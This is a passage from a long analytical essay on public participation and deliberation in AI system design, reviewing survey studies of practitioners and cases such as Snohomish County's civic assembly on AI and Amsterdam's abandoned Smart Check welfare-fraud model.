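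In 74 of the 80 projects, leads chose participants by what they presumed about a person's or group's background. One practitioner summed up the approach as "just talk to some of your friends". The other six teams found people through relationships they had built with a community. No project seems to have issued an open invitation, although some leads accepted volunteers who approached them.

Some participants were stand-ins for the people affected. One team asked educators to play the part of children, another used actors trained to play patients, and a third consulted colleagues in its own company who shared a background with the intended users. Stand-ins can catch obvious mistakes, but they don't live with the consequences as affected people do. A caseworker playing an applicant, for example, doesn't experience the wait for a payment.

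The pattern probably isn't limited to this sample. Kallina, Bohné and Singh (2025), in *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development*, report that Corbett and colleagues found a similar pattern in 2023 when they placed recent academic projects on Arnstein's ladder.

### Three wider collections

Magana Arango and Shilton, in *Frameworks, Methods and Shared Tasks* (2025), looked beyond academic papers. They searched Google, Google Scholar and YouTube in English and Spanish and found 95 projects around the world. Workshops and working groups were the most common methods (14 percent), followed by interviews (12 percent), crowdsourcing (7 percent) and surveys (4 percent).

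These figures are low for methods supposed to dominate. They are probably shares of all the method labels rather than of projects, because one project could carry several of about thirty labels. Among the 19 projects guided by inclusive design, 68 percent used at least one of the common qualitative methods.

Governments in this collection held some consultations that anyone could join. Canada's work on AI policy included public comment periods and seminars with activists, NGOs and citizens, alongside working groups and meetings with businesses. Colombia used comment periods and small groups of experts. Anyone can write in during a comment period, but the people who do don't have to respond to one another.

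*Voices in the Loop*, the 2026 catalogue of 131 records, gives the most encouraging picture. Its largest categories are community-led initiatives (39), co-design (26) and participatory governance (22). Public consultation and participatory audits account for only six records each. The catalogue lists participation at problem formulation in 85 records (65 percent), whereas Delgado and colleagues found that people could shape a system's scope and purpose in 10 percent of projects.

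*RelAItionship Building* (Kim, Balloli and colleagues, 2025) found that teams in 37 projects mostly recruited the system's intended users or the people who would create and label its data. In a welfare project, these would be caseworkers and data workers. Applicants would belong to another group, the people the system makes decisions about. Some teams deliberately left that group out. The designers of one tool for healthcare workers, for example, did not recruit patients, whose relationship to the tool was less direct.

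Researchers usually recruited participants themselves, most often through organisations such as nonprofits. This helps because a tenants' group, for example, can vouch for a researcher its members don't know. But people who don't belong to an organisation, or whose organisation doesn't answer emails, are unlikely to hear about the project, whereas an open meeting requires a public notice.

### Why the counts disagree

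The 2023 sample of 80 papers and the 2026 sample of 131 records can't show that projects progressed from consultation to community control, because their compilers used different rules for including projects.

Delgado and colleagues accepted any paper that described using participatory techniques to design an AI system, however little influence participants had. Rashid Mushkani, who compiled *Voices in the Loop*, required a documented mechanism through which people can influence decisions, and excluded projects that only tested a product on users. Many of the 57 teams that engaged people once would probably not have qualified. Because Mushkani's sample excludes the weakest participation, strong participation makes up a larger share of it.

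Even so, a mechanism for influence is weaker evidence than actual influence on decisions, since a complaints form can exist for years without changing anything. Mushkani kept some borderline cases where he could infer participation from governance documents, such as an entry in a city's algorithm register with documented oversight. He acknowledges such doubts by marking 24 of the 131 records as candidates for review, and a disproportionate share of these are policy and oversight projects.

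None of the four collections is a census, and their samples also overlap. Mushkani's 131 records build on the 95 from Magana Arango and Shilton, and Kim and colleagues drew cases from earlier reviews, including Delgado's. Magana Arango and Shilton wanted variety, so they stopped searching once further projects added no new region, method, theory or form of participation. This is a sensible way to find out what exists, but one unusual project can count for as much as dozens of ordinary ones.

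| Collection | How projects got in | What is most common | Category for open deliberative meetings? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delgado and colleagues, 80 papers | Computing papers that used participatory techniques | Eliciting preferences or values, usually once | No |
| Magana Arango and Shilton, 95 projects | Web searches for varied examples | Workshops and interviews | No; "panel / forum" and "round tables" come closest |
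| *Voices in the Loop*, 131 records | A documented way to influence decisions | Community-led initiatives | No; "public consultation" may include some |
| Kim and colleagues, 37 projects | Varied examples, many from earlier reviews | Recruiting users and data workers through organisations | No; "events" is a way of recruiting |

The last column matters because an open meeting about a fraud model might appear in these collections as a forum, a consultation or a workshop, or not at all. Such a meeting would leave minutes and perhaps a newspaper story, but nobody compiled these collections by searching council minutes. Some evidence has also disappeared. Magana Arango and Shilton noticed that Colombia's AI policy website went offline after a change of government.

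There is strong evidence that open meetings are rare in published research, where project leads chose nearly all the participants. The evidence is weaker for local government, which frequently holds open meetings but doesn't usually write papers about them.

### Whom companies involve

The best numbers for industry come from Kallina and colleagues, who surveyed 130 people working on AI systems and interviewed ten of them. They had respondents answer most questions about one specific system, which makes the answers more reliable than general statements of principle. Typical end users took part in 58 percent of cases and outside experts in 23 percent.

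| Group | Respondents who said the system affected it | Respondents who involved it |
|---|---|---|
| The general public | 28% | 4% |
| Affected people who do not use the system | 32% | 11% |

The 4 percent is about five respondents. The published percentages imply that 37 respondents expected their system to affect the public and that three of them (8 percent) had involved it, as had two of the other 93 (2 percent). Kallina and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between these rates and conclude that companies rarely involve affected groups without commercial importance, even when they expect to affect them. With only five cases, the test had little chance of detecting a difference, but the data do show that 34 of the 37 had not involved the public.

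Only 5 percent of respondents used any method that involves the public, so at most 5 percent held open meetings. The most common methods were prototype testing (42 percent) and usability testing (41 percent), both of which need something to test. Respondents mostly wanted to understand people's needs or make the system easier to use. Only 11 percent wanted to give agency to the people the system affects. By contrast, of the 29 organisations whose AI guidance Kallina and colleagues reviewed, 26 recommend participation partly to redistribute power.

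The survey has obvious weaknesses. Most respondents came from an online pool of paid research participants, 84 percent lived in Europe, and a quarter had worked on AI for less than a year. The invitation mentioned stakeholder involvement, so it probably attracted people who like the idea, and ordinary projects may consult people even less. However, 65 percent of the systems were for internal use, either at the respondent's own organisation or at a customer's. A warehouse that buys software to schedule its forklifts, for example, should talk to the drivers but doesn't need to hold a public meeting.

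### Money, time and training

Four interview studies give evidence on why participation is limited, but none reports that researchers asked practitioners why they hadn't held an open deliberative meeting. So even a well-documented obstacle to participation in general may be only a guess as an explanation for the lack of meetings. An obstacle is a more plausible explanation if it hinders meetings more than it hinders the interviews and workshops that teams do hold.

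Cost is the reason practitioners give most readily. For *Going public*, Groves, Peppin and colleagues (2023) interviewed nine people at commercial AI companies and three outside experts. They found that companies considered participation too expensive and its benefits too hard to measure. One interviewee wanted to do more participatory work but expected other work, such as making language models truthful, to come first. The academics who spoke to Kim and colleagues had to find money for community partners as well as for themselves, and one said that funding for such work was harder to get than funding for defence and security.

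Groves and colleagues report practitioners' testimony about cost but give no sums. A rough calculation for the invented city suggests that cost explains less than practitioners think. It is a good reason to avoid a panel, but not to choose interviews over an open meeting. If a panel of 100 people met for 20 hours and the city paid the $10 an hour that WeBuildAI's participants received, the payments alone would be $20,000. Moderators, experts, meals and recruitment by lot would cost extra. An open meeting needs no such payments and little recruitment. Interviews also take a lot of time. The Dutch researchers who studied brain surgery spent 315 hours on theirs, with 17 people. If preparing, moderating and writing up a two-hour open meeting takes 100 hours, which is only a guess, the city could hold three meetings for the same effort, in a hall it already owns.

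Academic timetables are also a problem. Researchers told Delgado and colleagues that they had to publish quickly, find funding for students and meet tenure requirements, and that some projects had to fit into a semester. One had started a multi-year project hoping that a grant would come later. A researcher in the study by Kim and colleagues left out one group because the ethics review and other logistics could have added years, and regretted the omission.

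These pressures explain well why 57 teams engaged people only once. They are not an obvious reason to avoid a meeting, which takes an evening, but they do make it harder to come back six months later and tell people what happened to their judgement. There may also be an ethics problem that doesn't come up in the interviews. A university can easily get consent forms from twelve invited people, but collecting them in a public hall is much more awkward because people walk in and out.

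The training of the people in charge is a more promising explanation. Delgado and colleagues found that teams relied on specialists in user experience and human-computer interaction (the study of how people use computers) to decide who would take part and how. Magana Arango and Shilton likewise trace the methods of academic projects to human-computer interaction and software research. People with this background know how to run a storyboard session but may never have moderated an argument between taxpayers and benefit claimants. Other teams lack even design skills. An AI researcher told Kim and colleagues that "we just do not have any of the expertise needed" to approach community members directly.

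Still, the practitioners Groves and colleagues interviewed knew of citizens' juries, cooperatives and deliberative methods, though they had little direct experience of using them. Lack of awareness alone therefore can't explain why their employers don't use these methods.

### Nothing left to decide

In most projects, someone decides the purpose before participants are involved. Delgado's interviewees described this in companies, universities and government. None of the ten practitioners Kallina and colleagues interviewed had set a system's objective together with its users or other affected people. Nearly all said their own management or a customer's had imposed the objective, but three had used outside views to check whether it was worth pursuing.

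The people who run participation exercises also tend to lack the power to act on the results. When Kallina and colleagues asked who decides which stakeholders to involve, 44 percent of respondents named the developers, 35 percent the top executives, and 9 percent user-experience researchers. One of Delgado's interviewees had become "a little jaded" about companies' willingness to change course.

In many academic projects, the problem is instead that there is no decision for the public to inform. Three of the five researchers Kim and colleagues interviewed said that nonprofits were no longer using the algorithms built for them. In some cases the researchers had moved to other universities, and in others the nonprofit had changed how it collected data. One collaboration broke down just before the launch, although the nonprofit's chief executive had been enthusiastic at the start. The partners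 sometimes gained other benefits, such as funding or better data collection. But people who attend a public meeting about a prototype that may never be used give up an evening with no one to act on their views.

This obstacle hinders an open deliberative meeting much more than an interview. Even after the city has approved the model, a designer can learn a lot by interviewing an applicant about a confusing letter. But if the only real choice has already been made, participants in a deliberative meeting will either waste their time on details or attack the premise. A manager who expects them to attack the premise has one more reason not to hold the meeting.

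Even when a project's purpose is fixed, there are still subjects for a meeting. If the invented city had committed to a model, residents could still argue about the threshold or about what investigators may do in people's homes. These decisions are important, and they remain open longer than the decision whether to build. A fixed purpose therefore explains why teams don't hold meetings about whether to build, but it only partly explains why they hold none at all.

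### Unwelcome answers

Eight of Kallina's ten interviewees said what they learned from stakeholders could conflict with their organisation's commercial interests, and seven said it could contradict what managers or colleagues personally believed. One predicted "we're going to get answers we don't want" and described pressure to produce the answers management wanted. Someone at a large technology company told Groves and colleagues about an instruction to "go back and get a different answer" from participants.

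That instruction makes sense only if the first answer is private. After private interviews, a team can interview twelve more people or give an awkward theme less space in its report. After an open meeting, everyone who attended knows what was said, and a journalist may have been among them. An organisation that fears refusal therefore has a good reason to prefer interviews. The fear is documented, but nobody quoted in these studies said it had led them to reject an open meeting. That connection is an inference, though a fairly safe one because an open meeting would cost so little.

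Some practitioners have better reasons for not consulting the public. Most of those who spoke to Groves and colleagues worried about tokenism and about exploiting people from marginalised groups. Many felt that they couldn't do deeper participation well within their constraints. One was tired of hearing a company call itself fair because it had "talked to some Black people". A conscientious employee may well decide against holding a meeting that would be dishonest.

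Trade secrecy is harder to assess. One interviewee thought that publishing details of a company's participatory methods might give away intellectual property, and others were nervous about publicity. These are reasons not to report participation, and if companies often leave it unreported, the counts for industry are too low. Secrecy plausibly prevents open meetings too, since a company can ask an interviewee to sign a confidentiality agreement but can't ask the public to. This argument is weaker for cities. Amsterdam, for example, described its fraud model in a public register.

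### Who would come, and what they would understand

None of the practitioners quoted in the four studies gives low turnout as a reason for not holding open meetings, perhaps because so few have tried. AI teams would have reason to expect it, since local meetings are well documented to draw small, unrepresentative groups.

The closest evidence is about invitations to organisations. A colleague of one of Kim's interviewees emailed dozens of local nonprofits, and none of the emails led to a collaboration. Another interviewee said that an unexpected offer of payment from researchers can look like "weird marketing research", and that some communities distrust a university because of how it has treated them in the past. The same people might well ignore a poster for a meeting. A poor response would hurt a meeting more than an interview study, because an interviewer can keep inviting people until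 enough agree, while a moderator has to work with whoever comes.

Poor turnout could also result from the other causes. People have little reason to attend a meeting that can't change anything. If a city held one meeting about the colour of a warning label and four people came, it would learn little about how many would come to discuss the model itself.

Several of the people Delgado and colleagues interviewed brought up technical difficulty. One researcher said that people without AI expertise "just cannot discuss it" unless someone explains what different design choices would do. Others thought that stakeholders had no idea how the technology worked or were bad at describing what they value. Delgado and colleagues accept that the problem is real. A model may combine more variables than anyone can follow, and retraining can change it after people have understood the first version.

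But technical material can be explained, and the researcher who raised the point was arguing that it should be. With help, people without training wrote fairness tests for a credit model, and even a two-hour meeting improved participants' knowledge in the American health care trial. Residents can discuss how many needless investigations are acceptable without knowing how a model combines its features. Technical difficulty is a reason to prepare a meeting properly and to leave some questions to specialists, but as an explanation for holding no meetings, it mostly reflects what practitioners believe about the public.

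### Systems without a town

The invented city's residents are the obvious public to consult about its model, because they pay for it, live under it and elect the council, but a chatbot has no obvious public. Three of Groves and colleagues' interviewees saw a need for participation around general-purpose systems, whose uses are hard to foresee, and two more worried about how to do it while the technology was changing so fast. One interviewee recalled bringing members of the public together to discuss the benefits and harms of AI models in general, but the exercise lacked focus and the company didn't think it had been useful. Product teams find it easier to ask a clear question because they know what they are building.

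Projects may not even know who is affected. One interviewee pointed out that someone who posted something online in 2007 could not have known that it would train a model more than a decade later, and thought the public should have a say for that reason. It would be hard to hold an open meeting for everyone who was online in 2007.

This problem affects open meetings more than panels, because organisers can recruit a panel from many countries, as Meta's forums did. It doesn't explain why open meetings are rare in hospitals, school districts or welfare offices, whose systems have a clear purpose and affect people in a known area.

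### If money were no obstacle

If a donor offered to pay for any amount of participation in the invented city's project, the city could train moderators, pay an independent statistician, provide childcare and keep the same staff for five years. The table shows how this funding would affect each proposed cause.

| Proposed cause | Evidence that it limits participation | Evidence that it prevents open meetings | Would it survive unlimited money? |
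|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | Documented in interviews | Weak, since meetings can cost less than interviews | No |
| Publication and funding cycles | Documented in interviews | Weak | Partly; careers would still reward quick papers |
| Training in design methods | Documented | Plausible | Mostly not, though habits last |
| Poor turnout | Thin for AI projects; strong for local meetings | Plausible | Partly; money can't buy trust |
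| Technical difficulty | Documented as a belief | Weak | Mostly not |
| Trade secrecy | Documented for reporting | Plausible for companies | Yes |
| Purpose fixed beforehand | Documented in counts and interviews | Strong for the decision to build | Yes |
| No decision to hand over | Documented in interviews | Strong, but indirect | Yes |
| Fear of refusal | Documented as fear of unwelcome answers | Plausible, and probably important | Yes |
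| No bounded public | Documented for general-purpose AI | Strong for companies with global products; absent for cities | Yes |

The causes that would remain are mainly about who decides, and the donor can't change that by giving more money. Money might even make one of them worse, because a city that has spent a year and a large budget on its model before consulting anyone will find a refusal harder to accept than a city that has spent a week on a proposal.

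A legal duty might do more to encourage participation. Most of the people Groves and colleagues interviewed wanted regulation for this purpose, and two suggested borrowing from the US approval process for medical devices, which they said requires patient involvement. Some evidence suggests that companies respond to law. Among Kallina's respondents, 28 percent gave legal requirements as a reason for involving stakeholders, and those who did ranked it as their second most important reason on average. Kallina and colleagues propose a compulsory impact assessment at the very start of a project, including a report on how the organisation agreed on the objective with affected communities.

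The best feature of that proposal is that it puts the discussion before the purpose is fixed. But an organisation could comply by interviewing six people it already knows, and one of Groves's interviewees expected companies to look for ways around any rule. A duty meant to produce open deliberative meetings would have to explicitly require them, along with a public answer from someone with the power to cancel the project. Without the required answer, the easiest way to comply would be to hold a well-attended meeting about a minor detail, such as the colour of the warning label.

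## Cases of public deliberation on AI systems

The Snohomish County Council in Washington State has come fairly close to offering residents both a discussion and an official response. In July 2025 it voted 3–1 to have a group of residents draft rules for the county's own use of AI. *Help the county write rules for AI's robots* (2026), an editorial in the local Herald, expected the council to say afterwards which proposals it would and wouldn't adopt, and why. The residents finished in June 2026, but the council's response is hard to find.

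### Snohomish County drafts rules for its own AI

Snohomish County, in the Seattle metropolitan area, has more than 870,000 residents. Its council chose a civic assembly, the usual American name for a citizens' assembly. Civic Genius, a programme of the nonprofit National Civic League, ran it with money from five foundations. The most detailed account is *Snohomish County looks to its residents for AI policy* (2026) by KNKX, a radio station that had earlier used public records to show how officials in nearby cities were writing emails, speeches and policy with ChatGPT. KNKX was involved in the events it covers, since organisers credit its reporting with prompting the assembly and its reporter spoke to the members.

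Civic Genius mailed 15,000 invitations to random addresses and used software to draw a representative sample from the people who replied, according to the National Civic League's *Snohomish County Civic Assembly on AI*. Barrett and Greene's *A New Way to Hear from the Public* adds that organisers delivered about 250 more invitations by hand to social service organisations and care providers, to reach people without a permanent address. The organisers selected 40 people, but 32 came on the first day and 29 finished, so some accounts describe an assembly of 40 and others one of 29. They paid each participant $500 for about 40 hours and provided childcare.

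Members spent most of the first weekend learning. They questioned law and technology professors, people from AI companies and a former prime minister of Norway, then looked through a list of AI tools the county already used, including Microsoft Copilot, cameras that read licence plates, and Cora, which helps 911 operators decide what to ask a caller. One member asked why they were there if the county was already using these tools.

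On the second weekend, the participants acted out scenes, such as a heart attack patient's call to a poorly functioning automated operator. They also began drafting proposals, which they stuck to the walls so that others could attach comments. One group wanted the county to stop using any system that an audit found to be wrong more than 15 percent of the time. Others thought 5 percent was a more appropriate limit.

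We can test that argument on the invented city's fraud model, which flags 1,000 of 10,000 applicants, 700 of them needlessly, and misses 200 of the 500 frauds. Its 900 mistakes give an error rate of 9 percent, which would meet the looser limit but not the stricter one. Yet seven in ten of the people it flags have done nothing wrong. A model that flags nobody would be useless, but it would make only 500 mistakes, an error rate of 5 percent. The error rate the members were debating means little until someone decides which mistakes to count, and that decision is much easier to make about a particular system.

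On the last weekend, members voted anonymously on their phones, and a proposal needed at least 80 percent support to pass. Sanford (2026), in *Citizens work together to come up with their county’s AI policies*, reports that 35 of more than 50 proposals passed.

| What the assembly recommended | Project decision it bears on |
|---|---|
| Use AI only if it is the best solution, given the scale of the problem and the tool's accuracy and accountability | Whether to build |
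| Make sure that humans always take the final decision | How staff use the output |
| Have an employee check any algorithmic outcome that harms a resident, and offer an appeal | Appeals |
| Tell residents at once when they are dealing with an AI system | Appeals, since people can't contest what they don't know about |
| Audit each system as often as its level of risk requires | Review after launch |
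| Create a human oversight board of independent experts, community members and county employees | Potentially all of them |

Only the recommendation in the first row was unanimous. Seven others got more than 95 percent, so at most one person opposed each of them if all 29 people voted. The most interesting result is the failure of a proposal for the county to use AI as a tool for employees and not to replace a whole department or type of job. It received 23 of 29 votes (79 percent) and needed 24.

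The 80 percent rule appeals to a council because it can assume that nearly every kind of resident who took part supports whatever passes. But the rule filters out the questions on which people's interests conflict most, such as jobs. The organisers partly addressed this by including proposals with between 50 and 80 percent support in the final document, where they were listed as having "broad support".

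Members also disagreed with the organisers about the agenda. Jillian Youngblood, the head of Civic Genius, had told The Herald that members would start with a blank page, but they were given a fixed question and facilitators steered them back to it. Jessica Rhodes, who works in an elementary school, found the facilitators dismissive whenever someone raised the environmental effects of data centres. She and a few others wrote environmental recommendations in their own time, and after some back-and-forth the facilitators added these as an appendix. Youngblood argued that they had to concentrate on what the county controls, which is reasonable if the aim is usable advice, though Rhodes had to work unpaid to get her subject into the document.

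No county employee addressed the assembly. Nate Nehring, one of the two councilmembers who sponsored it, had suggested sending IT staff, but the county executive kept them away to protect the independence of the process. Several members would have preferred to question the people whose work they were regulating. Independence seems a weak reason for refusing that, because answering questions in front of 29 sceptical residents doesn't give an employee control over what the residents write.

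### What the county has done so far

Members presented their report to the council on July 8, 2026. Sources differ on what the council had promised beforehand. The National Civic League mentions only a promise to receive the recommendations formally, which would not require the council to respond to them. *Civic Assembly develops AI guidelines for local government*, an article from the German direct-democracy campaign Mehr Demokratie, says the council had also agreed to respond.

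*Snohomish County Council recognizes civic assembly's work on AI* (Richmond, 2026) covered the council's recognition of the assembly a few days after the presentation. Jared Mead, the other sponsor, had told Sanford that the council probably couldn't adopt everything but that he would be disappointed if it filed the recommendations away. In November both sponsors were on the programme of New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI*, an online event about the lessons of the process. None of these accounts reports that the council has turned a recommendation into law or explained why it rejected one.

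No influence on decisions has therefore been documented so far. Five months isn't long for legislation, and any proposal still has to go through the ordinary public hearings. Those hearings will be a difficult test, because the people who usually attend could undo what a more representative group agreed.

### Amsterdam's welfare recipients say no

Unlike Snohomish's members, the members of Amsterdam's Participation Council discussed a single system, the welfare-fraud model Smart Check, before it went into use. The council was a standing advisory body of up to 15 benefit recipients, advocates and representatives of interest groups. Membership was neither open to everyone nor decided by lot, but the council had long experience of living on welfare, which most people in a random sample of the city would lack.

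City staff presented the plan in the autumn of 2021. According to openresearch.amsterdam, a platform for research about the city, they explained the model's purpose, data, variables and bias analysis, and took questions. The Participation Council then deliberated by itself before giving formal advice. Two further meetings with staff did not change its position, and in March 2022 it told the city to stop. The council argued that treating characteristics such as year of birth as signs of risk was discriminatory, and that the city was using citizens' data without enough transparency or democratic control. It also considered it disproportionate to process so much personal information to catch a small number of irregularities, since only around 3 percent of applications were fraudulent.

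The city followed some of this advice, but not the main part. It cut the number of variables and dropped some that could introduce bias, including age, which is a clear case of decision influence. In Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), pilot manager Paul de Koning doubts that the whole Participation Council would ever have supported the idea, because there was "too much emotion in that group". The members' letter about proportionality was not especially emotional, however. His remark looks like an example of Lynn Sanders's complaint about deliberation, that listeners discount people who sound upset.

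Elected politicians had even less say at this stage. City council members learned of the pilot in the month it was due to begin, after years of development. One of them, Elisabeth IJmker, felt the city was informing them rather than asking them.

### What the tests found

The city chose the standard that the same share of each group should be wrongly flagged. Most of the figures below come from Lighthouse Reports, which analysed results the city produced for it.

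| Who did the flagging | Who was more likely to be wrongly flagged |
|---|---|
| Caseworkers, without the model | Women; Dutch nationals |
| The first model, on past applications | People without Dutch citizenship (30% more likely); people with a non-Western nationality (almost twice as likely); men |
| The reweighted model, on past applications | Men; the gaps by nationality had largely gone |
| The reweighted model, in the 2023 pilot | Women (22% more likely than men); Dutch nationals |

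Reweighting means making some past cases count for more than others when the model learns. Among applicants whose applications had deserved investigation, Amsterdam gave less weight to non-Western applicants and more to Western ones. This worked on old applications, but on new ones the bias came back in the opposite direction. Lighthouse Reports also found that reweighting had widened the gap between full-time parents and other applicants. The city hadn't looked at parenthood in its bias analysis, though a discussion group that included a few single mothers might have suggested doing so.

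Accounts of the model's usefulness conflict. The journalists found that it flagged more people than before and was no better at picking the right ones. The account on openresearch.amsterdam is more favorable, reporting that the model appeared to do better than the old method and produced fewer false alarms, though the bias analysis was inconclusive. It is hard to compare the model with caseworkers, partly because Lighthouse Reports says that it replaced them during the pilot, so there were no parallel human decisions. In both accounts, the city couldn't rule out discrimination, which was the point that mattered politically.

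### What ended Smart Check

In late November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, told the city council that he had decided to stop the project. The evidence suggests that he did so because of the test results rather than the Participation Council's objections. The city had continued for 20 months after those objections, and he later said he would have found it very difficult to justify an algorithm with enormous bias. His staff, who had seen the same results, wanted perhaps another year to improve the model, so it is reasonable to think that the project would have continued if the results had been good.

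openresearch.amsterdam gives participation more credit. In its telling, the decision lay with the city council, whose concerns reflected those of the Participation Council. However, city councillors agreed to the stop only the following April, when the alderman had already made it. There is a better argument for indirect influence. The alderman expected other parties to criticise him, and rightly, if he went ahead. Welfare recipients had already spelled out that criticism, and so had the digital rights advocate Hans de Zwart, who formally recommended ending the project in early November 2023, only weeks before the announcement. It is impossible to separate the effect of his advice from that of the pilot results, which arrived at about the same time. Bad test results do more damage when somebody has publicly predicted them.

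The city never separately answered the objection about proportionality. Even if the pilot had shown perfectly equal errors, the city would still have been scoring every applicant to find the 3 percent, and the Participation Council would still have thought that wrong. Stopping the pilot also did not make the existing process fair. Caseworkers went back to choosing whom to investigate, with the biases shown in the table's first row. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member of the Participation Council, told the Pulitzer Center that her group had always said the old process was discriminatory too. A city welfare adviser said Amsterdam would not use AI to evaluate applicants again, so the recipients eventually got what they had asked for. The Participation Council has not existed since 2024.

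### Companies ask samples of the world

Meta's community forums, the deliberative polls it runs with Stanford, have much larger numbers of participants and much looser ties to any decision.

- In October 2023, 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States discussed AI chatbots, as Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Navigating the Future of AI* reports.
- In October 2024 the subject was AI agents, meaning systems that act on a user's behalf. Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta and Stanford’s Deliberative Democracy Lab Release Results from Second Community Forum* gives the questions, which were how agents should provide proactive, personalised experiences and how agents and users should interact.
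- In November 2025, 503 people in India and the United States discussed how people should use agents and where they see the most value in them. According to Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents*, Cohere, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft took part as well.

All of these questions take the product for granted. In a discussion of principles, someone can say that chatbots should not offer companionship, but the 2024 questions assume that agents will be proactive and personal.

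The forums' one real strength is that Stanford publishes the results, so anyone can compare what participants preferred with what Meta later sells. Broxmeyer (2024), a governance director at Meta, says in *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI* that the company wants other firms, researchers and governments to benefit from the results.

It is much harder to show that the preferences influenced Meta's decisions. Meta says that it works with teams across the company so that the findings "inform product and policy decisions", and notes that the forums often concern long-term questions. While the 2023 results were awaiting publication, a Meta speaker told Democracy Technologies that the firm was still working out how best to bring such input into its system, but that the commitment was "very real". Both statements may be sincere, but a company can truthfully say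 that a finding informed a decision that went the other way. To document influence, Meta would need to publish something like a list of the recommendations with its reply to each, including its reasons for any refusals.

### Sessions for anyone who comes

A 2018 New York City law created a task force to recommend how agencies should manage automated decision systems, a broad term for software that makes or supports official decisions. Its members came from city agencies, universities and advocacy groups, and they held public sessions in 2019. Some members complained that the city would not give them a list of the systems its agencies were using. As a result, the task force and the people who attended its sessions mostly discussed what counts as an automated decision and what agencies should disclose.

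The task force delivered its recommendations in November 2019, and the mayor created a post for an official to oversee the city's algorithms. This is a firmer result than the Snohomish or Meta cases have yet produced. It is unclear how much the public sessions contributed, since the task force had its own experts and the mayor could have created the post without consulting anyone. Residents did not decide whether any agency should keep a particular tool.

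Washington, DC, has held an online deliberation on its AI policy, which people could join without travelling. Experience with remote comment in Californian councils suggests that this brings in more people but doesn't much change which kinds of people take part. Dutch organisers have done more to reach different people by holding discussions of AI in community centres in marginalised neighbourhoods. A mother who would never answer a letter from the city might stay for a conversation in a building she already visits, and she is more likely than a randomly selected resident to have met a benefits investigator. These discussions inform residents, which is worthwhile, but they don't lead to decisions unless a decision-maker has agreed to listen.

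### Deliberation behind the agency's doors

Public agencies can also deliberate about a particular system without the public. The *Situate AI Guidebook*, by Kawakami and colleagues, is a toolkit for doing this early, when a public-sector system is still a proposal. The researchers designed it with agency leaders, AI developers, frontline workers and community advocates from four agencies and three advocacy groups in the United States. Its questions cover the proposed system's goals and intended use, its social and legal consequences, the limits of the data and model, and whether the organisation can govern it. The staff who work through them are supposed to decide whether to go ahead, and under what conditions.

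In the invented city, a caseworker could use these questions to tell a manager that past investigations are a poor record of fraud, before anyone has spent money on a model. Snohomish's members found that their county had already made this decision many times. The discussion is also deliberation in the ordinary sense, because people with different jobs give one another reasons.

It isn't political deliberation, though, because the participants work for the agency or come at its invitation, applicants can't listen in, and a manager who dislikes the conclusion may be able to overrule it quietly. It helps that advocates had a part in writing the questions, but even good questions about harm to families get less complete answers when no families are there to answer them. An agency could fix some of this with little effort by publishing its answers before it decides. People at a later public meeting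 could then debate a specific document, which participants in New York's sessions and Snohomish's assembly didn't have.

### General rules and particular models

| Case | Who took part | What they could discuss | What the authority did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snohomish County | 40 residents drawn by lot | Rules for all county AI | Received the recommendations; no adoption reported |
| Amsterdam | A standing council of up to 15 | One model, including whether to use it | Removed variables, refused to stop, then stopped after the pilot |
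| Meta's forums | Samples from several countries | Principles for chatbots and agents | Said that findings inform its decisions |
| New York City | Anyone, at the public sessions | How agencies should manage automated decisions | Created an oversight post |
| *Situate AI Guidebook* | Agency staff and invited partners | Whether to pursue one proposal | Depends on the agency |

The more public the discussion, the more general its subject tends to be. The Snohomish, Meta, New York and Washington, DC, discussions all covered AI policy or a whole class of products. The two cases about a single system took place in a small advisory body and inside an agency.

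These few well-known cases aren't a representative sample, so they can't establish how common the pattern is. Events about general policy attract foundations, universities and reporters, while an argument about one school's software may be recorded only in meeting minutes. Snohomish doesn't fit the pattern perfectly, since its members looked at named tools and worried about Cora in particular. But their recommendations apply to every system, and none of the accounts describes a vote on whether the county should keep Cora. In New York, the missing list of systems suggests that officials can restrict people to general recommendations when they would have preferred to address specific systems. The pattern is also consistent with the limits on participation inside projects, where someone has usually fixed the purpose before the public hears about it.

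There is a decent case for recommending general rules rather than judging particular systems. Twenty-nine people can't spend three weekends on each program a county buys, and a council legislates for all those programs at once. A general rule is also harder for a vendor to lobby against than a verdict on its product, and people who don't yet know which system will affect them may judge more impartially.

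Smart Check shows what such rules can miss. If Amsterdam had adopted Snohomish's main recommendations in 2021, the model would have satisfied most of them. Employees checked each flag and made the final decision. The city described the algorithm in a public register, tested it repeatedly for bias, and used a type of model that let people see which facts had raised a score. Only the rule that AI must be the best solution might have stopped it, and the officials who had spent years on the project believed that it was. The Participation Council disagreed, and could explain why only because it had seen the actual variables and the actual fraud rate.

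General rules should therefore be applied by someone who doesn't already want the answer to be yes. Snohomish's proposed oversight board could do that, since members want it to classify each system by risk and plan its audits. If the council creates the board, its value to residents will depend on details the accounts don't give, such as whether it can halt a system, whether it meets in public, and who picks the community members. If it can only advise, it would be in much the same position as the Participation Council in March 2022.

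### Machines as moderators and as members

Two quite different kinds of proposal from 2026 would use AI to make deliberation cheap enough to repeat. This would help if every contested model needed its own discussion.

With an AI mediator, real participants write down their opinions, a language model drafts a statement that it predicts most of them will endorse, and they criticise the draft until they have a version they prefer. Google DeepMind tested a system of this kind, the Habermas Machine, on British participants, who more often than not preferred its statements to those of human mediators. The invented city could run such a process with all 10,000 applicants, whereas a hall might hold 200. As in interviews, whoever drafts the synthesis can omit or soften an awkward point, and fluent wording makes this harder to notice. A participant can read the draft and reject it, but she may not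 get a chance to press the taxpayer on why he thinks as he does, so the group could agree on wording without exchanging many reasons.

Simulated participants replace people with a language model, which is given a profile, such as a 34-year-old single mother on benefits, and produces what that person might say. Organisers could sensibly use this in preparation, to find arguments missing from the briefing materials or to spot confusing questions. It might even help a panel on which no member has ever been investigated.

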